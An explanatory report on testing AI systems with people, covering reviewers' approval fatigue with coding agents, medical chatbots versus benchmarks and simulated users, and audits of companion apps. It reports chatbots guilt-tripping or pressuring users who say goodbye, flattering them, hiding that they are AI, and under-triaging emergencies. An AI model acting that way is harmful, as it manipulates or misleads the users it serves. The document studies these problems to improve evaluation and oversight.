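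Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so a company could get almost any result by choosing which defects to plant. Testing several defects of each kind and reporting the results separately would make this harder. People also improve once they suspect that errors have been planted. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. How each person responds to their first planted error is therefore the best guide to their ordinary behaviour.

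A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs a larger study before anyone designs around it.

### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate is not enough to show that this is happening. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but a reviewer who made no mistakes would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless.

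Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

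The company published these figures to promote an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files. Something other than fatigue may also explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the beginning. A team can rule this out by randomly assigning people to see the dangerous command early or late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, it would need about 105 people in each group.

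Reports from actual use are consistent with these findings but can't show how common the problem is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper attributes automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of requests per session, which is plausible but was not measured. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

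Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that fatigue is the whole problem, because the groups that received fewer requests stopped a smaller share of unwanted actions. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had already approved the rest, and blocked 54%. A third group set rules in advance for matters such as spending money and received about 11 requests each. Their rules and later decisions stopped only 40% of the unwanted actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

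Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan did not test this. The comparison is limited because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and because sessions of about 11 minutes are too short to tire anyone much. Still, it shows that a team can't assume fewer requests mean greater safety.

### Reviewing as a job

Some organisations pay people to review AI output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on at least five a week. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work but didn't measure how many errors they caught.

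The tutors could manage the workload but found the task repetitive, and they did not know whether their comments changed anything. After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now choose conversations with a filter, share them with one another, save them for later, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best, but they were still unsure whether the work mattered.

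Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design could not remove those doubts. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them shape the assistant, so tutors could see no effect from them apart from that one revision. The tutors also lacked a common standard. One objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Someone on the teaching staff has to decide how much of a solution the assistant may give away before an interface can display that rule.

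Seeded-error tests also need such a rule. The Seattle Aquarium charges different prices on different days, and participants in the Microsoft study differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Until the tester decides which price is correct, the tester can't tell which participants missed the error.

### Can a better display make review work?

The best evidence that a fuller display can help comes from Hossain and colleagues, who found that people approved fewer than half as many bad requests with the fullest display as with the shortest. Designers can also ask people to review an agent's plan rather than its individual requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because of taste rather than an error, but they evidently do read the plans.

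Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's work is itself too demanding. A reviewer has to understand the work, follow a long series of steps and foresee their consequences, while also trying to get something done. They add that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills that review requires. They think better tools are necessary but won't prevent fatigue in long sessions or make up for missing expertise. Their argument draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. This supports the point about expertise, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

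The two positions fit different errors. When a display puts a forgotten instruction next to the action that breaks it, people catch more of those errors. The display helps much less when the reviewer has to think of a case nobody has written down, such as the refund. For those cases, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest listing the requirements that the automatic checks have not covered. A team could try this with the same silent defects.

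Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the normal work of people who review as a job, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of baggage. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or switch to another task. The researchers acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

Someone using an agent at home has no colleague to take over. If a test shows that such users miss most errors of a certain kind, the designers should limit the damage these errors can do instead of adding another request for approval. The agent could hold an e-mail for ten minutes before sending it, or move files to a folder from which the user can restore them.

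## Can benchmarks and simulated users replace tests with real people?

Recruiting people to check an agent's work can take weeks, and the results may be out of date once the model changes. Developers therefore rely heavily on two substitutes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as medical exam questions. A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person, which lets a team run thousands of conversations overnight. Both save a lot of work if they predict what happens when real people use the system.

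The most thorough check of that assumption is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested large language models (LLMs) with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

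Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

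| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

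On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, even though one correct condition was enough to count. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

This gap of 60 percentage points is for naming a condition, and the gap was much smaller for choosing the right course of action, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Testing the models alone would have shown that they often chose the wrong level of care, but not that people did about as well without them.

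### Where the right answers were lost

The models missed some correct answers because people never gave them the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case, and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One person assigned the gallstones case left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

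Small omissions could greatly change a model's advice. Two people whose case was a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had started suddenly. The model advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would normally ask how such a headache began.

The models also made mistakes. One focused too much on the words "Saudi Arabia", a minor detail in a participant's message. Another gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, though the participants lived in the UK.

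More correct answers were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below their average when working alone. The share of people who named one in their final answer was at least 34 points lower than that. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

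Command R+'s responses included a relevant condition most often, but its users' answers included the fewest relevant conditions on average. Although the differences between the models were small, a team that graded only the transcripts could have chosen the model that helped people least.

The two kinds of loss need different fixes. A chatbot that asks users questions could elicit symptoms they left out, while one that ends with a single clear recommendation might help people who can't choose between several suggestions. A team would have to test both changes with people, because the study compared existing models, not alternative designs.

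The participants were also not ill. They had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't have, but they couldn't feel the pain or answer questions the description didn't cover. Fear might make a real patient more careful or less able to explain what is wrong. The study is therefore better evidence that people and models communicate badly than of how often patients at home make the wrong decision.

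### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues next checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the conditions in their cases. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. For several cases, a model scored above 80% on the related exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the case correctly. Across the cases, exam scores and people's results were largely unrelated.

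Part of that mismatch may be due to chance, because some conditions had very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one wrong answer changed the score by 17 points. More questions would make the score steadier, but they wouldn't test whether someone forgets to mention a symptom.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no new symptoms. It discussed each case ten times with each of the three models, 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the results for real people.

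This simulator barely showed which cases cause the most trouble. A simulator that did could be useful even if it were always too optimistic. When simulated patients using GPT-4o chose the right course of action 10 percentage points more often in one case than in another, real people did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to real people's. The simulated patients were also far too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case.

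These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten cases and one simulator, and another simulator might have done better. But the prompt was adapted from what Bean and colleagues considered the best existing method for simulating medical conversations, so a developer in 2024 could easily have used something similar.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, has said that its newer models ask more follow-up questions. These questions could recover some of the missing symptoms if the models ask them when they need to. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice that includes newer models such as GPT-5.5, suggests that they often don't. Even with extra prompting, the 11 models recognised on average only 33.5% of the situations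 in which they needed more information, and they often recommended non-urgent care instead.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, offered an experimental Google chatbot to people with real symptoms through the Fitbit app. It randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers could check the results for 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. The four versions that asked for more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one.

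The study measured whether the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions, not what people concluded or did. It therefore supports having the chatbot interview users to recover missing symptoms, but doesn't show whether people would choose well from the resulting list. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used in the user-led conversations, is also old.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by Bean and colleagues with current models and real participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still cited their figures as evidence of the gap between how well models perform alone and how well they perform with real users. Newer models may have narrowed this gap considerably, or they may have widened it by improving mainly when working alone.

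### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A dispute in early 2026 showed how much a test's format can affect its result. On 7 January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health advice to the public. Two days later, researchers began a three-day test of its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 51.6% of emergencies, the feature recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

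The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as laboratory results. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts. For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

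The 51.6% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 responses about worsening asthma, but only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Pooling all six emergencies gives a rate of 17%. The results are strong evidence of a problem with the asthma case, but 51.6% is not a reliable estimate for emergencies in general.

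According to Pulse, a publication for health professionals, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continuously updates the model. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) also criticised the test's format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The prompts told ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

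Across five other models and 17 cases, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when messages like those a patient might write replaced the exam format. In a closer look at asthma, each model received the same information 25 times with the four letters and 25 times without.

| Model | Recommended emergency care when choosing a letter | Recommended emergency care in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
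| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Forcing a model to choose a letter can clearly make it look more dangerous than it is, but this may not explain what happened with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They also used 17 cases written by language models instead of the original cases.

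Their smaller checks with the original prompts give reason for doubt. With one asthma prompt in its original format, two of the five models recommended emergency care. When the researchers removed the format but kept the patient's question, only one of ten responses clearly recommended it. When they kept only the patient's description, none did. In the original format, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 variants of the asthma prompt that had no laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 15 of those 16. Since the format was the same, something else about the product or its model must have contributed to the under-triage.

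The format also can't explain a fault in the product's crisis banner, which directs people with suicidal thoughts to a helpline. With the same format, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results.

Neither study used real patients or had members of the public read the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models decide which level of care each free-text reply recommended. A worried parent might read the same reply differently, especially if the advice to go to hospital comes after several reassuring paragraphs. Researchers could test this by having people describe an asthma attack to the product in their own words, read its reply, and then decide whether to go to hospital.

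### How realistic are simulated users?

Outside medicine, researchers have also compared simulated users with real people. Much of this work uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

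They measured how people and simulators communicate, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. For each behaviour, they calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is how often the simulator shows the behaviour, and H is how often people do. If people express annoyance in 20% of conversations and the simulator does so in 5%, the score is 100 × 2 × 5 / 25 = 40. The overall score averages the scores for the four kinds of behaviour with two other measures, how closely the agent's success rates and the ratings of the conversations matched between simulated and real users. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

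The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and changed course after an error when people would have objected. This made the agent's work easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulators also rated the conversations too favourably.

Using a more capable model doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 scored 72.4, hardly better than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Four models trained to behave like users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. A simulator needs to be forgetful and vague in the ways people are, but developers usually train models to be clear and helpful.

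The choice of simulator also affects the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same customer service agent but changed the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a company could report an improvement of almost nine percentage points without changing its product.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. Among US participants, success rates with people and with simulated users differed by an average of 15 percentage points across levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. Some of this second difference is expected, because the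 researchers had picked those tasks after five failures in a row, and some of those failures may have been bad luck.

Simulated users were a worse substitute for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English, differing from real users by an average of 20.3 points and 11.7 points, respectively. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American English (39.4%, compared with 50.6%). A team that tested only with simulated users could miss both this lower success rate and the test's lower accuracy for the same group.

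Researchers are trying to build better simulators. *KnowSim* (2026) describes one that tracks what the user knows as the conversation continues. It also compares the simulator's ranking of different conditions with the ranking from human participants. Every simulator needs this kind of check, because conversations that look realistic can still favour the wrong design.

### Three kinds of test on the same application

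The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining tests with and without people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications were tested on three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot (for protecting private information), planning a meal (for harms from personalisation), and planning a trip (for confident false statements).

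NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing, each with a different purpose. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming puts the application under stress, and field testing shows how people use it. For example, a field tester planned a meal around their own diet and then answered questions such as how likely they were to cook it.

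Trained annotators judged the conversations from all three levels, and testers in the red-teaming and field tests also answered questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The table gives its results for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
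| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST (2025) warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful because each had a different task, so the table can be read only across the rows. The fixed prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than ordinary use did, and the television guide much safer. A developer therefore can't assume that model testing is always too strict or always too lenient.

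The prompts may explain the meal planner's result. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and they included requests for food suitable for a vegetarian, a person with a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease. Field testers could ask about any meal, and many of their requests may have been easier to meet.

The scores also differ in whose judgements they include. The model testing score comes from annotators alone, while the red teaming and field testing scores average the annotators' judgements with the testers' opinions. In the field test of the television guide, the testers' answers gave a risk score of 5.00, compared with 3.58 from the annotators. Using only the annotators' scores, the guide gets 2.29 in model testing, 3.75 in red teaming and 3.58 in field testing, so it no longer looks riskier in field testing than in red teaming. The meal planner still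 scores higher in model testing (6.30) than in red teaming (3.74) or field testing (3.56).

Differences of a few tenths between these scores mean little because NIST did not publish margins of error. It plans to work on measuring uncertainty. Testers may also be poor judges of some risks. For example, a person planning a trip to an unfamiliar city may not notice that the application has invented a landmark.

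Better scenarios could make all three kinds of test more informative. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) suggest that unrealistic scenarios are one reason AI systems perform worse in real use than in research tests. They asked experts in financial services how their organisations use AI, including who is affected and what could go wrong. A language model expanded the answers into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed its work at each of three stages. A team could give the same scenarios to simulated users and human participants, which would make the results easier to compare.

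### Does the rater know who is asking?

Even a realistic conversation can receive the wrong safety rating if the rater knows nothing about the user. Advice to eat less is harmless for many people but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. They had healthcare and finance professionals describe people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

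The researchers then had each answer rated twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once with a description of the person asking and once without. Without the description, the typical rating was 5, or "safe". With it, the rating fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, and stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for people with low vulnerability.

The rater was OpenAI's o3 model, and the researchers did not systematically compare its ratings with those of human experts. A model told that someone is poor and ill may lower its rating more than a doctor or financial adviser would. The direction of the change is therefore more convincing than its size, especially since the ratings changed in the same direction for all three models and both subjects.

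Adding up to five facts about users' circumstances to each question did not fully close the gap, whether the researchers chose the facts that users said they were most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most important. A test that relies on simulated users should therefore give the rater the user's full profile, including facts that the simulated user never mentions.

### When simulation is enough

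Simulation is much better than human testing for checking many situations. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports about 6,000 conversational turns between simulated users and three medical chatbots. One chatbot, based in Kenya, gives advice on diabetes and healthy living. Its simulated users mentioned emergency symptoms during routine questions about diet and exercise, and some played women with emergencies after childbirth. Leaving real patients in those situations to test the chatbot would be unsafe.

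A team can also repeat a simulation after every update, and auditors can likewise use simulated conversations to look for manipulation. But repeatable results can still be inaccurate. The simulated patients in the study by Bean and colleagues were extremely consistent but did not predict what people would do.

Tests with real people take more money and time than simulations, but the difference is smaller than it may seem. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. These payments exclude the doctors' and researchers' time, but a simulation also needs well-written cases and someone to judge the replies. Publication took almost 16 months more, but a company testing its own product doesn't have to wait for that.

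Simulation is most reliable for showing that a fault exists. Suppose a simulated member of the health insurer from the earlier example asks the symptom checker about a new exercise plan and mentions chest pain in passing. If the chatbot discusses only the exercise, the team has found a fault, as long as a real person could have written that message, even if the simulated member is too polite. But a thousand good replies to simulated members don't show that real members will mention their chest pain, or that they will call an ambulance when the chatbot tells them to.

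The insurer could therefore run simulated conversations after each update, and test with people before launch and after any major change. In the tests with people, one group would use the chatbot and a control group would use its normal sources. If 43% of the control group chose the right course of action, the team would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 53%. Paying each person £2.25 would cost less than £2,000 in total. The team could then test simulated users on the same cases. If the simulated users easily handle the cases that real people get wrong, the team should not use the simulator to decide which version of the chatbot is safer.

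## How can an auditor detect manipulative design from outside the company?

A health insurer has good reason to test whether its symptom checker works, but a company whose chatbot talks customers out of leaving has much less reason to investigate it and hardly any to publish the findings. Outsiders can often detect manipulative design themselves, because it has no effect unless users encounter it. If they suspect it, an algorithm audit can produce a count that others can verify. A company could run nearly all the same tests before release.

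### The steps of an outside audit

Suppose a consumer group suspects that gyms' chatbots put pressure on members who want to cancel. It could audit them in six steps:

1. Choose one practice. "The chatbot is manipulative" is too vague to count, but "the chatbot appeals to guilt after a member asks to cancel" is specific enough.
2. Write a definition that two people would apply in the same way, with borderline examples. "We're sorry to see you go" might be acceptable, and "Your trainer will be so disappointed in you" a violation.
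3. Sample systems and situations. The group could take the 20 largest gym chains, not only those with many complaints, and vary the member's reason for leaving.
4. Query the chatbots or walk through the product. Each conversation starts from a new account so that earlier ones can't affect it, and the group repeats each one because replies vary.
5. Code the results. Two people label every reply separately, ideally without knowing which gym it came from.
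6. Test the effect on people. The group randomly assigns volunteers to see a guilt-inducing reply or a neutral one, and records how many go on to cancel.

Simple agreement between coders can be misleading when violations are rare. If each coder labels 10% of replies as violations at random, they will still agree on 82% of the replies (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

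Coders who agree on 91% of these replies therefore have a kappa of only 0.5, or (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18.

An outside audit can show what a chatbot does, but rarely why. Auditors can't see the company's instructions to the model, how developers trained it, or whether the company compared several versions and kept the one that lost the fewest users. They also don't know how often real users encounter manipulative design, or whether long-standing users get different replies than new users do. The company may also change the model the day after the audit.

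### When users of companion apps say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit when users stay longer. A goodbye is a useful moment to audit because the user has just said they want to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching 25,658 conversations for 60 common farewells. Users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% of those with the well-being app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The researchers later summarise this as nearly a quarter of users, but that fits only Cleverbot. The share across all three sources is about 13% of conversations. The share was higher in long conversations,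 sometimes above 50%.

The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and then the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and analysed only the replies on which they agreed. Their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

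PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59.0% of its replies, Talkie in 57.0%, Replika in 31.0%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. The table shows how common each tactic was in the audit and how people responded to it in two later experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages people sent afterwards | Time they stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
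|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
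| Acts as if the user can't leave | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

In the first experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Each received one of the replies in the table and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The researchers describe the largest increase as 14-fold, but the ratio is that large because almost nobody wrote anything after the neutral goodbye. The hint at something unsaid led to about three more messages and 80 more seconds of chatting.

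People mostly stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the app. The possessive replies made people want to stop using it, but the hint did not, although it had kept people longest. An auditor who relied on complaints would therefore probably miss the most effective tactic.

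These experiments don't show how much of the effect is due to manipulation, because the neutral goodbye closed the conversation while most of the other replies invited an answer. A better comparison would include a harmless question, such as "Goodbye! Are you doing anything nice tonight?" Participants also said goodbye because the instructions told them to, and they had used the companion for only 15 minutes. Researchers need longer studies to learn how such replies affect users over weeks.

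Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts to leave, so its true rate in this test is very likely below 1.5%. This is strong evidence that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but weaker evidence about why Flourish does so. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, and at the time it carried no advertising and sold no premium extras. But it also differs from the other apps in its purpose and characters. On Character.ai, for example, users write many of the characters, so a possessive reply may come from another user's description, though the company still decides which characters to show.

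### A walk through five apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined companion apps' screens as well as their conversations, using a method close to heuristic evaluation. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that simulated relationships and let people customise the character.

One researcher followed a script through each app on a phone that held no personal data and recorded the screen. The first round covered signing up and creating a character. The second covered everything available without payment, including the settings, shops and games. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled the subscription. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. For the second and third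 rounds, two people annotated each app separately and then compared notes.

They recorded dark patterns, mainly in how each app presented information and choices. They also recorded human-like design, such as claims that a character feels hungry or went for a walk.

| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Human-like design | Stereotypes and erotica |
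|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 | 55 |

More than half of the problems with choices were lopsided designs, such as a large "subscribe" button with a small X for declining. Paradot announced that a character was forming memories, then showed a sales pitch when the user tried to read them. Linky paid users in its own currency for turning on notifications. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" when the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app.

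A walk-through can find tricks that no list of test messages would reveal, such as a charge that appears only after several taps. But its counts shouldn't be used to rank apps, because an app with more screens offers more places to find problems, and one prominent trick may do more harm than ten small ones. The annotators also disagreed about 23 of the 276 dark patterns, often over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. In 20 of the 171 cases of human-like design, they couldn't tell whether the words came from the app's fixed text or from the model, and the fix depends on which it was. The results describe the apps as a new user would have found them in November 2025.

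### Automated audits

Developers release new models too often for people to walk through every product again. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks for manipulative replies, in which one language model answers test messages and another judges the answers. Kran and colleagues published one of the first, DarkBench, in 2025. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a newer one in *EUDAIMONIA*. It is based on a code of conduct they developed with advice from psychologists and from safety staff at AI companies.

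| | DarkBench | EUDAIMONIA |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages | Examples written by hand, which a language model helped to expand | 322 real opening messages to ChatGPT and 647 rewritten ones |
| What counts as a violation | Includes excessive agreement, favouring a brand, implying human feelings, changing content without making that clear, and harmful output | Breaking one of nine rules, for example by flattering the user, hiding that it is an AI, inventing a personal life or prolonging the conversation |
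| Scoring | A language model judges each conversation | A language model judges 3,147 combinations of message and rule |
| Main result | Dark patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models | Violations in 13.8% to 67.3% of checks across 26 models |

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the description of DarkBench's method, and *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) is the source for its main result. Percentages from DarkBench and EUDAIMONIA are not comparable because the two benchmarks count different things. Harmful output, for example, is a safety problem but not necessarily manipulation. EUDAIMONIA has no rule about brands, so a model that secretly favours one could still score well.

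EUDAIMONIA found the highest and lowest failure rates in two xAI models. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok-4.7 on general tests of ability. Across all models, the two most common failures were not making clear that the user was talking to an AI when the user seemed to think otherwise, and offering the model as a substitute for human company. Each occurred in 63% of the relevant checks.

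These percentages overstate how often people get such replies in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule. They also sent each message without any operator instructions, so the results describe the models themselves rather than products built on them. For example, a companion app built on Grok-4.7 could instruct the model to act like a jealous girlfriend.

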